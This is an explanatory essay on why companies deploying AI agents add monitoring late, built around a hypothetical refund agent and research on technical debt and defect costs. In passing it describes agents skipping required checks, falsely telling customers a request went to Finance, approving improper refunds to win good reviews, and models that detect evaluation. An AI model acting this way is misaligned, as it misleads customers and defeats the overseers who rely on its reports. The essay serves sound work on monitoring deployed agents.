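# Why safety controls are added late in AI products

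## What monitoring an AI product involves and what counts as late

Monitoring an AI product means collecting and analysing data on the system while customers use it, to detect unwanted behaviour and prompt a response. It is one of several safety controls, which are measures that detect, limit or stop harmful behaviour. Others include output filters, permission limits and human approval. Companies that put AI into their products often start monitoring only after release, and some start only after the product has done harm.

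A developer and a deployer usually share the work. The developer builds the AI model or system (the EU's AI Act says "provider"), and the deployer uses it in its own product or operations. One company can be both. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a customer-service agent at the food-delivery company Keeta, notes that a deployer that uses another company's proprietary model has limited control over how the model behaves and when it changes.

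*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation. That definition would include collecting logs that nobody reads. A narrower meaning is more useful for safety, because unread logs cannot prevent harm. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses "observability" for the logs, metrics and traces (records of each request's path through the system) from which staff can see what a system did. Monitoring in this narrower sense needs observability and adds analysis and a response. Evaluation means scoring a system's outputs against a standard, which a team can do before release on test cases or afterwards on live conversations.

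### A refund agent, from prototype to first serious error

Suppose an online retailer sets up a customer-service agent, a language model that reads a customer's message, looks up records and calls software tools, one of which issues refunds. The retailer rents the model from a developer, so the retailer is the deployer. Agents like this are now ordinary products. Amazon's cloud business sells agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), and Keeta runs its own agent in seven regions.

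Its written procedure follows the one in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which built a test environment to study automatic checks on agents. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and check that the order is eligible. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and its reply may assert only what the records support.

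In January the engineers try the prototype on a few dozen orders. In some runs the agent issues the refund without checking eligibility. Nobody notices, because every test order happens to be eligible and the refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has done the check. Mohammadi's refund tool has the same gap on purpose, since a real payments interface would have it too. On 2 March the agent goes live for one customer in twenty, and on 1 April for all of them. The system logs every conversation and tool call from the first day, and a dashboard shows response times and error rates.

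On 20 April the retailer cuts the return window for electronics from 30 days to 14. Skipping the eligibility check now costs the retailer money, because the agent refunds orders that no longer qualify. Customers get a polite reply and a refund, and none of them complain. On 4 May the team begins scoring a weekly sample of replies, and the scores are good. On 18 June, 59 days after the policy change, an accountant comparing refunds with order dates finds several hundred refunds for orders that didn't qualify. The engineers rewrite the agent's instructions that afternoon. On 6 July they switch on an alert that notifies a named employee whenever the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, and on 13 July they give that employee a button that suspends the refund tool.

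The retailer could have added a control at almost any point in this history. In January it could have changed the refund tool to refuse payment unless the order had passed the check. This permission limit would have prevented this particular fault more reliably than any monitoring. The engineers could also have tested the agent on ineligible orders. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends such stress tests, along with output validation, senior review where revenue is at stake, rollback and audit trails.

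Before 2 March the retailer could have set a release gate, a check that a product must pass before it goes live. At Keeta, a new version of the model first runs through a simulated test compiled from the current procedure, and the simulated conversations are then inspected. The combined score must at least match that of the version in service. Keeta then compares the new version live with the model it would replace, and a person must approve it. During the pilot, the retailer had so few customers that an employee could have approved each refund by hand. The policy change in April was an obvious time to run the tests again.

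### What there is to watch

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides a live system into five layers. A fault that starts in one layer often becomes visible only in another.

The incoming data is the earliest of them, and here it consists of order records, delivery dates and the text of the returns policy. Teams check that the data is complete, current and in the expected format, and that it still resembles the data used in development. If the nightly job that copies delivery dates fails, the retailer's agent will apply the right rule to the wrong date, and later stages will appear to work normally.

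Monitoring also covers the model's outputs. With a fraud classifier, a team can count wrong predictions once it learns which cases were fraud. With a language model, someone has to judge whether each reply is correct, relevant and within policy, and a model handling refunds can go wrong in many ways. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which the agent is asked to confirm a goodwill credit that none of its tools can issue. In another, a customer demands far more than the agent may offer, and a typical wrong reply falsely claims that the request has gone to Finance. In a third, the company's own instructions require the agent to tell that lie. A monitor that scored replies against those instructions would let the lie through, so someone has to choose the standard carefully for the scores to be meaningful.

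The agent's steps and tool calls are a separate layer to monitor, because an agent can give an acceptable reply after taking the wrong steps. Usually the problem is a skipped step. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that checks tool-using agents against written manuals, 76% of failed checks were for a required call that the agent never made.

Mohammadi measured how much a monitor misses when it reads only an agent's replies, using 400 recorded runs of a refund agent, 100 of them clean and 300 with one planted fault each. Four of the six fault types, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply to the customer unchanged. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the clean runs from which Mohammadi had made them just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When given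 the full record and told to check every step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It was much worse at catching promises that Mohammadi had inserted into the reply. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A refund agent therefore needs checks on its replies as well as on its steps.

Operations teams already know how to monitor the infrastructure layer by tracking whether servers are available, how heavily loaded they are, and how often requests fail. *AI Application Operations* (2026) cites reviews which found that much industrial monitoring stays close to technical measures like these and neglects fairness and business impact.

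The last layer to monitor is the effects on users and the business, such as whether customers got what they were entitled to, whether anyone suffered harm, and whether the company kept to the law. These effects show whether a statistical change matters to anybody, but they are easy to misread. Future Humanism gives a second-hand account of a case attributed to IBM, in which an agent approved improper refunds because they brought good reviews. Customer satisfaction would have looked excellent throughout. Jiang and colleagues also caution that a low satisfaction score is not enough to confirm that the agent made an error.

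### Why a system can run smoothly while its answers get worse

The retailer's dashboard shows nothing unusual that spring. The agent answers within seconds, and the payments interface returns a success code for every refund, including the improper ones. Naveed and colleagues observe that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety declines. Leest and colleagues, who ran focus groups with 37 practitioners, call such failures silent because the system makes wrong decisions without crashing or logging an error.

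Part of the reason is that a decision is correct only under the current rules and facts, which change. Jiang and colleagues describe how, for a customer-service agent, business owners revise the procedure, tool formats change, and engineers patch the prompt in a hurry. Behaviour that was correct last week can then be wrong even though nobody has changed the model. The retailer's agent did the same thing on 19 April and 21 April, but it lost the company money only the second time. The customers change as well. If word spreads that the agent refunds freely, more people with doubtful claims will write to it, and the mix of requests will become less like anything in the January tests.

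### Logging, scoring, alerting and stopping

Companies that tell a survey they monitor their AI may be doing four quite different things. Some keep logs, some also score the outputs, some alert a person to bad scores, and some can stop the system when that happens. Naveed and colleagues distinguish these by dividing monitoring into six stages: define what to watch, observe it, detect problems, notify someone, analyse the cause and respond. In their scheme, "observation is not itself a judgement", and an alert does not fix a problem by itself.

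The retailer gained the four capabilities on different dates, so its delay in a survey would depend on which capability counted as monitoring.

| What the retailer had | Working from | Days after first live use | Effect on the improper refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of conversations and tool calls | 2 March | 0 | None, because nobody read them |
| Scores for a weekly sample of replies | 4 May | 63 | None, because the replies looked normal |
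| An alert to a named employee when a refund skips the check | 6 July | 126 | Would have revealed them on the day they began |
| A button that suspends the refund tool | 13 July | 133 | Would have ended them within minutes of an alert |

Logs are still useful. Without them, the accountant's discovery in June would have led to weeks of guesswork about the cause, and the engineers could not have built the July alert.

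Scores depend on what the scorer looks at. Keeta's agent shows this in live company work, as Mohammadi's experiment does in the laboratory. After its initial training, Keeta's model completed substantially more simulated cases than the same model without that training, but inspection of its conversations confirmed more failures. Its rate of confirmed bad cases was 6.42%, against 4.60% for the rented model Keeta wanted to replace. A team that counted only completed cases would have thought the model ready after the initial training. Five rounds of finding failures and retraining on them reduced the rate of confirmed bad cases to 1.97%.

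If many alerts are false alarms, the employees who check them will soon read them less carefully. Mohammadi's step-checking model raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but a sample of that size is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If one conversation in twenty contained a fault, a rate that high would make nearly half of all alerts false.

Stopping an AI tool depends on authority as much as on engineering. Between 6 and 13 July, the retailer's employee would have learned of a bad refund at once but would then have had to find an engineer willing to switch off the tool.

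### Adoption lag and the meaning of "late"

The time between a system's first live use and the first working monitoring of its behaviour is the adoption lag:

adoption lag = date of first working monitoring − date of first live use

For the retailer, the lag is 126 days, from 2 March to 6 July. Both dates take some judgement. Counting from the full release on 1 April would shorten the lag to 96 days, but the pilot already involved real customers and their money, and the definition from Rao and colleagues also counts from partial operation. The July alert marks the end of the lag because it analyses the agent's behaviour and notifies someone who can respond. The logs do not count because nobody analysed them, and the weekly scores do not count because they covered only the wording of replies, not what the agent was doing with the refund tool. The button is a valuable safety control, but it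 arrived a week after monitoring was working.

The lag cannot be negative, because there is no live use to monitor before release. Some kinds of monitoring must start even later. The retailer learns that a customer sent back the wrong item only when the parcel reaches the warehouse, perhaps three weeks after the refund. Jiang and colleagues found that certain rare failures emerge only once a model is in use and faces situations that its own earlier actions created. According to Rao and colleagues, tests before release can also miss problems because they take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different behaviour at different times, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated.

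Monitoring is late if it was not ready at release but could have been. A deployer is ready if it has decided what to watch, tried the checks on simulated conversations, and named the person who receives the alerts. Starting some measurements after launch does not in itself make a deployer late. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring and review as an activity that most risk-management standards spread across the whole process, from planning to mitigation, which suggests the same timing. In the retailer's case, a measure based on returned parcels could not have started before late March, so that delay was not the company's fault. But the eligibility alert needed only the written procedure and the tool logs, both of which existed on 2 March, so all 126 days of its delay were avoidable.

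There are four competing explanations for delays like this one. The first is that waiting is a sound decision for a young product whose makers do not yet know whether anyone wants it. The second is that waiting is a mistake, because faults become more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a system. The third is that the deployer has little incentive to hurry, because customers and other outsiders bear much of the harm. The fourth is that monitoring is hard to specify and is nobody's job, so even companies that want it delay it.

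## The view that waiting is a sound decision for a young product

The case for waiting starts from the fact that most new products fail, and a company that builds monitoring for a product nobody wants has wasted its money. The evidence comes mostly from research on technical debt and on software startups, which are new companies with little money that try to grow fast. Technical debt means engineering shortcuts that save time now but require extra work later. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. The principal is the work of removing the shortcut, and the interest is the extra effort that every change takes until then. Late monitoring looks like technical debt. The retailer that launched its refund agent without an eligibility alert saved some engineering time in March and did the work in July.

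### Why startups put speed first

Giardino, Paternoster and colleagues interviewed the CEO or CTO of 13 startups, 12 of them founded between 2009 and 2012 (*Software Development in Startup Companies*, 2016). They used grounded theory, a method of building a theory from the data collected. Two of the researchers labelled statements in the transcripts, grouped the labels and looked for causal links between the groups. The team began with eight companies, added five to test the emerging theory, and stopped when new interviews added almost nothing. The resulting Greenfield Startup Model has seven broad categories, and the central one is speeding up development.

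In the model, the causes begin with a startup's shortage of people, money and, above all, time. The startup also doesn't know what customers want, and it can find out only by giving them something to try. So the team builds a rough version with few features, releases it, watches how people use it and changes it. Twelve of the 13 companies released a first product within six months of having the idea, and one deployed new code between 5 and 20 times a day. Documentation, planning and automated tests would slow the team down, and much of that work would go into features it may soon drop. Founders who write about their failed startups often describe spending months on an ambitious first release that contained little anyone needed.

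These startups worked on ease of use, because confused visitors leave. But reliability could wait, since early users forgive faults in a new product and report them. One interviewee said that a week in production was enough to identify 90% of the bugs.

The model also predicts a later slowdown. A startup that survives gains users and hires developers, who struggle with code that the founders understood but never documented. The team has to stop adding features and rewrite parts of the product, so performance drops for a while before growth resumes. One interviewee found it painful to move the company's code to a standard framework, but did not regret delaying the move. If the product fails instead, the company never has to fix its technical debt, which some researchers call "debt amnesty".

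The interviewees had some reason to remember events this way, because most of their companies were doing well. None of the companies gave the researchers project plans or bug records to check these accounts against, and the sample included no founders whose companies had failed because of shortcuts.

### Deliberate debt and the "good enough level"

For *Embracing Technical Debt, from a Startup Company Perspective* (2018), Besker, Martini and colleagues asked 16 professionals at seven startups in Sweden and New Zealand about shortcuts they had taken on purpose. An interviewee at a software company said it had spent 10% of what its product would have cost without technical debt, so it would have saved the other 90% if the product had failed. A founder of a retail startup thought it silly to build anything without technical debt before proving that it would bring in revenue. At a medical startup,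 by contrast, the senior developers were used to thorough testing, and an interviewee suspected that they had over-engineered the product.

Besker and colleagues use the term "good enough level" for the amount of debt at which the benefits of speed balance the trouble the debt will cause. The level changes as the company grows. Before the first sale, the team needs only to understand its field's technology and deliver a usable first version. Once it has customers, it should remove the debt that blocks features they need, along with any bad code that new developers are likely to copy. When it starts selling to many customers, it needs a design that can handle them, and tools and processes to limit new debt. A startup that follows this pattern tolerates less debt at each phase, so the argument for starting without monitoring does not justify leaving it out as the company grows.

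The same interviews give reason to doubt that the startups always took on debt deliberately. None of the seven had a systematic development process. At all but one, developers chose for themselves when to take a shortcut, usually without discussing it with anyone. Two startups had hired outside consultants to write the first version, so the people who took on the debt were not the ones who would have to repay it. An interviewee at one of these startups said that such consultants do the least the contract requires, and both startups later replaced most of the code.

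### When the shortcuts start to cause trouble

*Exploration of Technical Debt in Start-ups* (Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 86 startups between December 2016 and June 2017. Respondents, most of them founders, rated statements about their product and team from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). Startups that had not yet released a product reported almost no architectural debt. Ratings were higher among those that had, highest among companies trying to win many customers, and slightly lower among mature companies. Teams of nine or more people reported worse code than smaller teams. Technical debt therefore seems to grow as startups gain customers and staff, as the Greenfield model predicts, although the survey compared different companies rather than following the same ones over time.

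Klotins and colleagues found no statistically significant association between testing debt and problems with quality or productivity, even though startups reported more debt in testing than in code, architecture or documentation (a median of 3, against 2 for each of the others). This result especially helps the case for waiting, because testing is the closest of the four to monitoring. But it doesn't show that young companies can do without either. The survey defined testing debt as a lack of automated tests, and many of the startups tested by hand. It also recorded only the quality problems that respondents knew about.

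Companies that had closed and companies that had been acquired both reported more technical debt than active ones. Since being acquired is often a success, the higher debt among closed companies doesn't necessarily mean that debt contributed to their closing. Klotins and colleagues suggest that debt may become visible when another team takes over the product and lacks the original developers' knowledge of it.

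Later researchers agree more about the harm technical debt causes than about how to remedy it. *Management of Technical Debt in Startups* (Rando, Leal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Ten reported rising maintenance costs and nine reported slower feature delivery. Rando and colleagues accept some debt in the early phases if the startup has a way to control it and a plan to remove it, but they found few standard practices for doing either. One of the 14 studies, *The Negative Implications of Technical Debt on Software Startups*, draws on interviews with 17 people at five startups and links the effects of early debt to dissatisfied customers.

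Customers' reactions also seem to prompt startups to act. Besker and colleagues cite earlier research by Gralha and others, who found that startups begin to record their debt when they gain employees and features, and begin to control it when customers leave or complain more. Waiting for such reactions can work when a product is slow or broken, but it would not have worked for the retailer, whose customers never complained.

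### How missing monitoring differs from untidy code

Besker and colleagues adopt a definition of technical debt that limits its impact to a system's internal qualities, mainly how easily developers can maintain and change it. In their interviews, teams that were not growing left their debt alone because it troubled only the developers, who were used to it. An AI agent that misinforms customers or pays out the wrong sums harms people outside the development team from the first day. The research on startups therefore supports postponing monitoring only where a fault would do little harm to anyone outside the team.

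Many startups don't wait when a component could lose data or severely damage the product or its users. Giardino and colleagues found that engineers set up a reasonable level of automated testing for such components. They also warn that their model may not fit markets such as banking, where customers expect security from the start.

Research on security debt, the unresolved vulnerabilities that build up when teams postpone security work, is more relevant to the problem of missing monitoring. For *Security Debt in Practice*, Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood (2025) interviewed 22 software practitioners in ten countries, most of them not in startups. The practitioners named lack of time as the cause most often. Nearly all saw the debt mainly as a long-term risk, which helps explain why teams put near-term deadlines first. Most would fix the most severe problems first, and three would postpone the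 deadline if necessary. One had worked with a financial company where a breach led to an investigation of the whole system and an expensive overhaul. Another, an AI consultant at a startup, said the firm kept strictly to its deadlines but used overtime and a dedicated testing team to complete necessary fixes. The same consultant described an incident in which exposed keys in a digital wallet system caused financial losses and slowed the project. These recollections don't show how often postponed security work leads to a breach.

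The startups in the three main studies all operated before companies began selling agents built on large language models. Recent research on AI and technical debt looks at code that AI has written. *TODO* (2026) examines 81 comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts in code involving generative AI. Compared with ordinary admissions of shortcuts, a smaller share concern design and a larger share concern unfinished requirements and testing. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traces debt through 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 repositories and concludes that AI coding assistants bring hidden maintenance costs. If AI makes features quicker to write but people still have to check them, a hurried team will have more checking to postpone.

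### A rule for deciding when to build

The argument for waiting can be put as a comparison of costs. Let c be the cost of building monitoring now. A firm that waits avoids this cost but faces two others. If the product survives, which has probability s, the firm must build the monitoring later at k times the present cost. On average this comes to s·k·c. A serious incident may also happen in the meantime, with probability p, and cause a total loss L. The firm bears a share b of that loss, and customers and other outsiders bear the rest, so the firm's expected loss is b·p·L. It should build monitoring now if

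c < s·k·c + b·p·L

Suppose, for illustration, that building monitoring costs $60,000 now and would cost 1.5 times as much later, though the evidence on that multiple is disputed. The product has a 30% chance of surviving, slightly above the 25% implied by the 75% startup failure rate that Klotins and colleagues call optimistic. The chance of a serious incident during the wait is 2%, and the firm would bear a tenth of the $5 million loss. The expected cost of building later is 0.3 × 1.5 × $60,000, or $27,000, and the firm's expected loss from an incident is 0.1 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $10,000. Waiting therefore costs $37,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for building now, so the firm waits.

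The table changes one number at a time and shows where the answer flips.

| Quantity | Base case | Building now is cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| How many times dearer monitoring is later (k) | 1.5 | above about 2.8 |
| Chance that the product survives (s) | 30% | above about 56% |
| Chance of a serious incident while waiting (p) | 2% | above 6.6% |
| Total loss from an incident (L) | $5 million | above $16.5 million |
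| Cost of monitoring now (c) | $60,000 | below about $18,000 |

Any single estimate would have to be far off to make waiting the more expensive choice for a startup. The cost of monitoring is perhaps the most likely to change that much. If coding agents cut the cost of building monitoring by 70%, the firm in the example should build it immediately.

The rule understates the case for waiting in several ways. It does not discount later costs, although money spent next year matters less to a startup than money spent today. It assumes that monitoring would prevent the whole loss, which no monitoring does, and it ignores the cost of running the system and answering alerts. For a startup, c should also include the cost of any delay to the first release, which may matter more than the engineers' pay.

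But the rule also leaves out benefits of waiting. A startup releases early to learn, partly from records of what its agent does with real customers. The rule assigns no value to that knowledge or to the freedom to decide later, once the firm knows more about its product. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) analyzes early software experiments using real options, a branch of finance that puts a price on such freedom.

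The rule also treats monitoring as a single purchase, but a firm can buy it in parts. Suppose that, with every other number unchanged, one alert on the most dangerous action costs $5,000 and would prevent half of the expected loss. Waiting to build it costs $2,250 (0.3 × 1.5 × $5,000) plus $5,000 in expected losses, and the total of $7,250 is more than the alert costs now. The remaining monitoring costs $55,000 now and would prevent the other half of the loss, but postponing it costs only $29,750. The firm should therefore build the alert before release and leave the rest until it knows whether the product will last. The retailer's eligibility alert was of this kind.

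### Unpaid debts, misjudged risks and large firms

The rule depends on a firm building the monitoring once its product has survived, but firms often don't. Of the seven startups that Besker and colleagues studied, two had not yet done any large clean-up of their code, though both planned one. Giardino and colleagues describe how developers come to fear changing a product that works. A practitioner interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues recalled a one-time password feature that the team delayed and then implemented badly, with few people available to test it.

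A short wait can thus become a long one, and the risk grows with it. If the 2% chance of an incident covers six months, it rises to about 11% over three years for a product that stays in use. The firm's expected loss then rises from $10,000 to about $57,000, nearly the cost of building monitoring at the start. A firm that waits therefore needs a date or an event, such as signing its hundredth customer, at which someone must reconsider the decision.

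Founders may also misjudge the chance of an incident. About half of the respondents to Klotins and colleagues' survey had less than six months' startup experience when they joined their company, and the researchers suspect that less skilled teams may not notice the debt they create. Experience with one product doesn't help much, because a founder would need about 44 comparable waiting periods without an incident to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below the 6.6% in the table. A founder usually has only one such period, and without monitoring may not know whether an incident occurred during it. The retailer's managers would have called the refund agent safe on any day between 20 April and 18 June.

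The startups' reason for waiting doesn't apply to large firms. An established company that has decided to keep an AI product might put its chance of survival at 90%. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected cost of waiting is $81,000 for the later work plus $10,000 in losses, against $60,000 for building now. Waiting would be the wrong choice even if an incident were impossible, because building later has a higher expected cost whenever s times k is greater than one. A large firm also exposes more customers from the first day, which raises both the chance and the size of a loss, and it may already have logging and alerting tools that reduce the cost of monitoring.

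The retailer could reasonably have called its agent an experiment on 2 March, when one customer in twenty was using it. By 1 April it had chosen to offer the agent to everyone. Most of the uncertainty that justified waiting was gone by then, but the alert was still three months away.

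## The view that waiting raises the cost, and the test of that claim

In the timing rule, k is the factor by which the cost of monitoring rises if a firm builds it later. The startup in the example should wait if k is 1.5 and build at once if k is above about 2.8. Many software engineers would expect a much higher k because they believe in the delayed issue effect, the claim that a defect takes far more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system. If this claim is right, launching an AI product without monitoring is an expensive mistake, because faults stay in the product unnoticed and engineers must later fit monitoring into a system that has grown without it.

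### How an early mistake spreads

A software team decides what a product must do, then designs it, writes the code, tests it and documents it. Each step relies on the ones before. Boehm (1983) argued in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* that fixing an early mistake late means reworking and retesting a large stock of designs, code, documents and training material. McConnell (2001) writes in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user manual.

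McConnell also describes a team that believes it is 30 days from shipping. To save time, it attaches the printing function to the code that draws the screen. Three months later, the product still hasn't shipped and trial users dislike the printing. Because the team kept building on the shortcut, the two functions have become so entangled that separating them is slow and risky.

### Boehm's curve and the "shift left" argument

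Barry Boehm, then at the defence contractor TRW, first reported the effect in 1976 and described it in detail in the 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The data came from large projects at TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. In the version that later writers often cite, a mistake in the requirements costs 1 unit to fix while the team is still writing them, 5 units during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Boehm's figures for small projects rose less steeply.

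Twenty years later, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that a fix after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than one during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. Good architecture could also reduce the ratio in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

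Such ratios became a standard argument for "shifting left", or moving testing or security work to an earlier stage of development. *Software Development's Defect Cost Increase* (2023), a poster from McConnell's firm Construx, puts the saving in rework from removing defects early at 90–99%, which corresponds to a ratio of 10 to 100. The software vendor Synopsys cites the rising cost of repair to urge customers to fix security problems early. In a paper, IBM advertises savings of up to 200 to 1. That figure seems to come from multiplying two estimates, that a fix costs up to ten times less in the requirements stage than in coding, and twenty times more in maintenance than in coding.

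### The origin of the "100 times" figure

Synopsys attributes its numbers to the "Systems Sciences Institute at IBM", as many other web pages do. In two notes titled *Pressman Ratios*, Laurent Bossavit, who investigates well-known claims about software, traced this attribution to a best-selling textbook by Roger Pressman. Pressman gives the relative cost of correcting an error as 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. He cites course notes from 1981, so any project data behind them must date from that year or earlier. The institute was a training programme for IBM staff, and Bossavit found no sign that it had done the research itself.

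Later writers made the source look stronger than it was. In a 2003 article, Geer and others called the course notes a "monograph", and one of them, Andrew Jaquith, repeated the description in a 2007 book on security metrics. In a 2006 web article, Mukesh Soni garbled the ratios so badly that the sentence no longer made sense. Bossavit found a phrase from that sentence on about 130 web pages and in nine scholarly articles.

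Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things (2021), concludes that the IBM chart is, as far as anybody knows, "completely made up". That claim is stronger than Bossavit's evidence supports, since the course notes may have drawn on real projects. A developer who worked at Bell Labs in the early 1980s writes in Off the Wall Security (2023) that the ratios were probably about right for the worst cases of that time, when more than 20 programmers might share one computer. Even if they were, they would be a poor guide to the cost of changing a web service today.

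### How Menzies and colleagues tested the effect

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues first traced nearly every citation for the effect to Boehm's 1981 book or related works. They found only nine sources that drew on real projects, and nobody can now check the data behind most of them.

*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimated the cost of fixing requirements errors in systems such as large spacecraft and military aircraft. Compared with fixing an error in the requirements phase, it put the cost at 21 to 78 times as much during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 times as much once the system was in operation. The paper cited nine earlier sources in support, but Menzies and colleagues found that only one, Boehm's book, rested on real project data and that four were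 fictitious examples. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, the increase was much smaller for certain noncritical defects, which took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

Menzies and colleagues took new data from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the four researchers worked. The institute teaches the Team Software Process, in which developers record their working time to the minute and log every defect. By November 2014 its database held 47,376 defect logs from 212 projects. The researchers excluded projects with fewer than 30 defects, which left 171 projects dating from 2006 to 2014. These included banking systems, consumer applications, aviation software and medical devices.

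These records count as a defect any change needed to correct a finished piece of work. A typing error counts if a reviewer finds it, but not if the programmer notices it while still writing. Each log gives the phases in which the defect arose and was removed. To estimate the time per defect, the researchers divided the total working time spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects it dealt with. If three people each spend 30 minutes on a review and find nine defects, the time per defect is ten minutes. This includes finding the problem, repairing it and checking the repair.

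This method can overstate the cost of late fixes, because a long test that finds few defects produces a high average cost per defect. That makes the lack of a steep rise more convincing. But averaging can also hide a very difficult defect if the same test found many easy ones.

For defects that arose in the same phase, the statistical test compared groups that teams removed in different phases. The Scott-Knott procedure looks for the split that best divides these groups into faster and slower sets. The researchers accepted a split only if the difference was significant at the 99% level in repeated resampling of the data, and if a random defect from the slower set would take longer than one from the faster set at least 60% of the time. Groups that the procedure could not separate received the same rank.

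| Phase in which the defect arose | Median time in the earliest removal phase | Median time in the latest removal phase | Ratio | Statistically distinct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes (design inspection) | 11 minutes (system test) | 1.1 | No |
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) | 3.0 | Yes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) | 1.8 | No |
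| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) | 1.3 | No |
| Coding | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) | 1.6 | No |

Only planning defects showed a statistically distinct rise in the time needed to fix them, which was threefold. Even among slow cases, the time rose only modestly. Nine in ten coding defects took up to 35 minutes each to fix in code review and up to 60 minutes in acceptance testing.

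Menzies and colleagues conclude that their data held "no trace" of the effect. That is fair if the effect means a tenfold or fiftyfold increase, but the data are compatible with a smaller one. Requirements defects took nearly twice as long to resolve in system test as in requirements review, and times in system test varied so widely that a real doubling could easily have been statistically insignificant.

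### What the 171 projects leave open

All the projects used the same disciplined method, which puts great effort into early reviews. Teams removed 44% of defects before coding began, so fewer early mistakes could spread. Most projects were also small. The median one lasted 61 days and had a team of six, and Boehm had never claimed the steep curve applied to work of that size. The researchers did not separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

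The biggest gap for a deployer is that none of the data came from after delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported a steep rise well before that point, about fortyfold by acceptance testing, so some of it should have appeared in their data. This answers Boehm's curve well, but it can't show what happens to a product that customers have used for a year. Later repairs to software inside physical devices can be ruinously expensive. The embedded-software blog betterembsw (2016) gives the example of recalling a fleet of cars to install a fix, at far more than 100 times the early cost. A deployer avoids this expense if its AI agent runs on its own servers.

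In a review also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Wilson (2021) describes teaching Boehm's curve for more than twenty years and giving it up after reading the paper. All four undergraduate textbooks that Wilson still owned present the exponential version.

### McConnell's defence and a more modest curve

McConnell had defended the rule in 2001 against an earlier group of critics, who said that new ways of working had made late changes easy. He answered that code, tests and manuals depend on the requirements whether a team delivers everything at once or in small steps. Short steps, he argued, help only because less work is built on a mistake before users notice it. The main recent evidence was a 1998 report from Hughes Aircraft, where the average requirements defect took ten times as much effort to correct in system testing as during requirements analysis. Menzies and colleagues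 read the same report, which covers more than 66,000 defects, as early evidence that the effort need not rise exponentially or at every stage of development. The report's tables are partly obscured and the raw data are unavailable, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

In The Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Derek Jones found a gentler rise. Jones plotted about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project against the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. The time to fix a defect grew roughly with the square root of that number, so a defect found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. The plot covers only one project and treats all phases as equally far apart. Jones also points out that finding mistakes early has a cost, which supporters of the rule tend to leave out. People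 who won't read a requirements document may be happy to try a working program.

These findings fit together if the cost of a late fix depends on how much other work relies on the mistake. Little work does in a two-month project, but almost everything may in a spacecraft. Menzies and colleagues allow that the effect may persist for the basic architecture of a large system, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, even if the teams writing its radar displays can change their minds at little expense. Wayne tentatively reaches a similar view from other studies, which is that the defects that take longest to fix tend to be design problems, such as features that interfere with each other.

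### What the numbers do to the timing rule

The ratios in these studies are for repairing defects, which is a different job from building monitoring, so they are only rough candidates for k. The table uses three of them in the startup example and keeps the example's other numbers, including the 30% chance of survival.

| k | Source of the ratio | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice for the startup | Building now is cheaper if the chance of survival is above |
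|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Coding defects in Menzies and colleagues' data | $38,800 | Wait | 52% |
| 3 | Planning defects in the same data | $64,000 | Build now, narrowly | 28% |
| 50 | Boehm's curve, from requirements to testing | $910,000 | Build now | 2% |

At k = 3, building now and waiting cost the startup about the same. If it first buys the $5,000 alert on its most dangerous action, postponing the other $55,000 of work costs $54,500 on average, so waiting is $500 cheaper. Boehm's ratio would make waiting foolish for almost any product. An established company should build now at all three values of k, as it should at 1.5, so the dispute over k matters mainly to firms that don't yet know whether their product will last.

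### Which monitoring is cheap to add later

None of these measurements comes from a team adding monitoring to an AI agent. The evidence on ordinary software is also thin. Capers Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, notes that most companies do not measure what they spend on repairing defects. Third Bit's *Time Spent on Hardening* (2025) reports that a dozen researchers, when asked about studies of how much effort hardening software takes, knew of none that addressed the question directly. The best available guide is the mechanism McConnell describes, which suggests k differs greatly from one part of monitoring to another.

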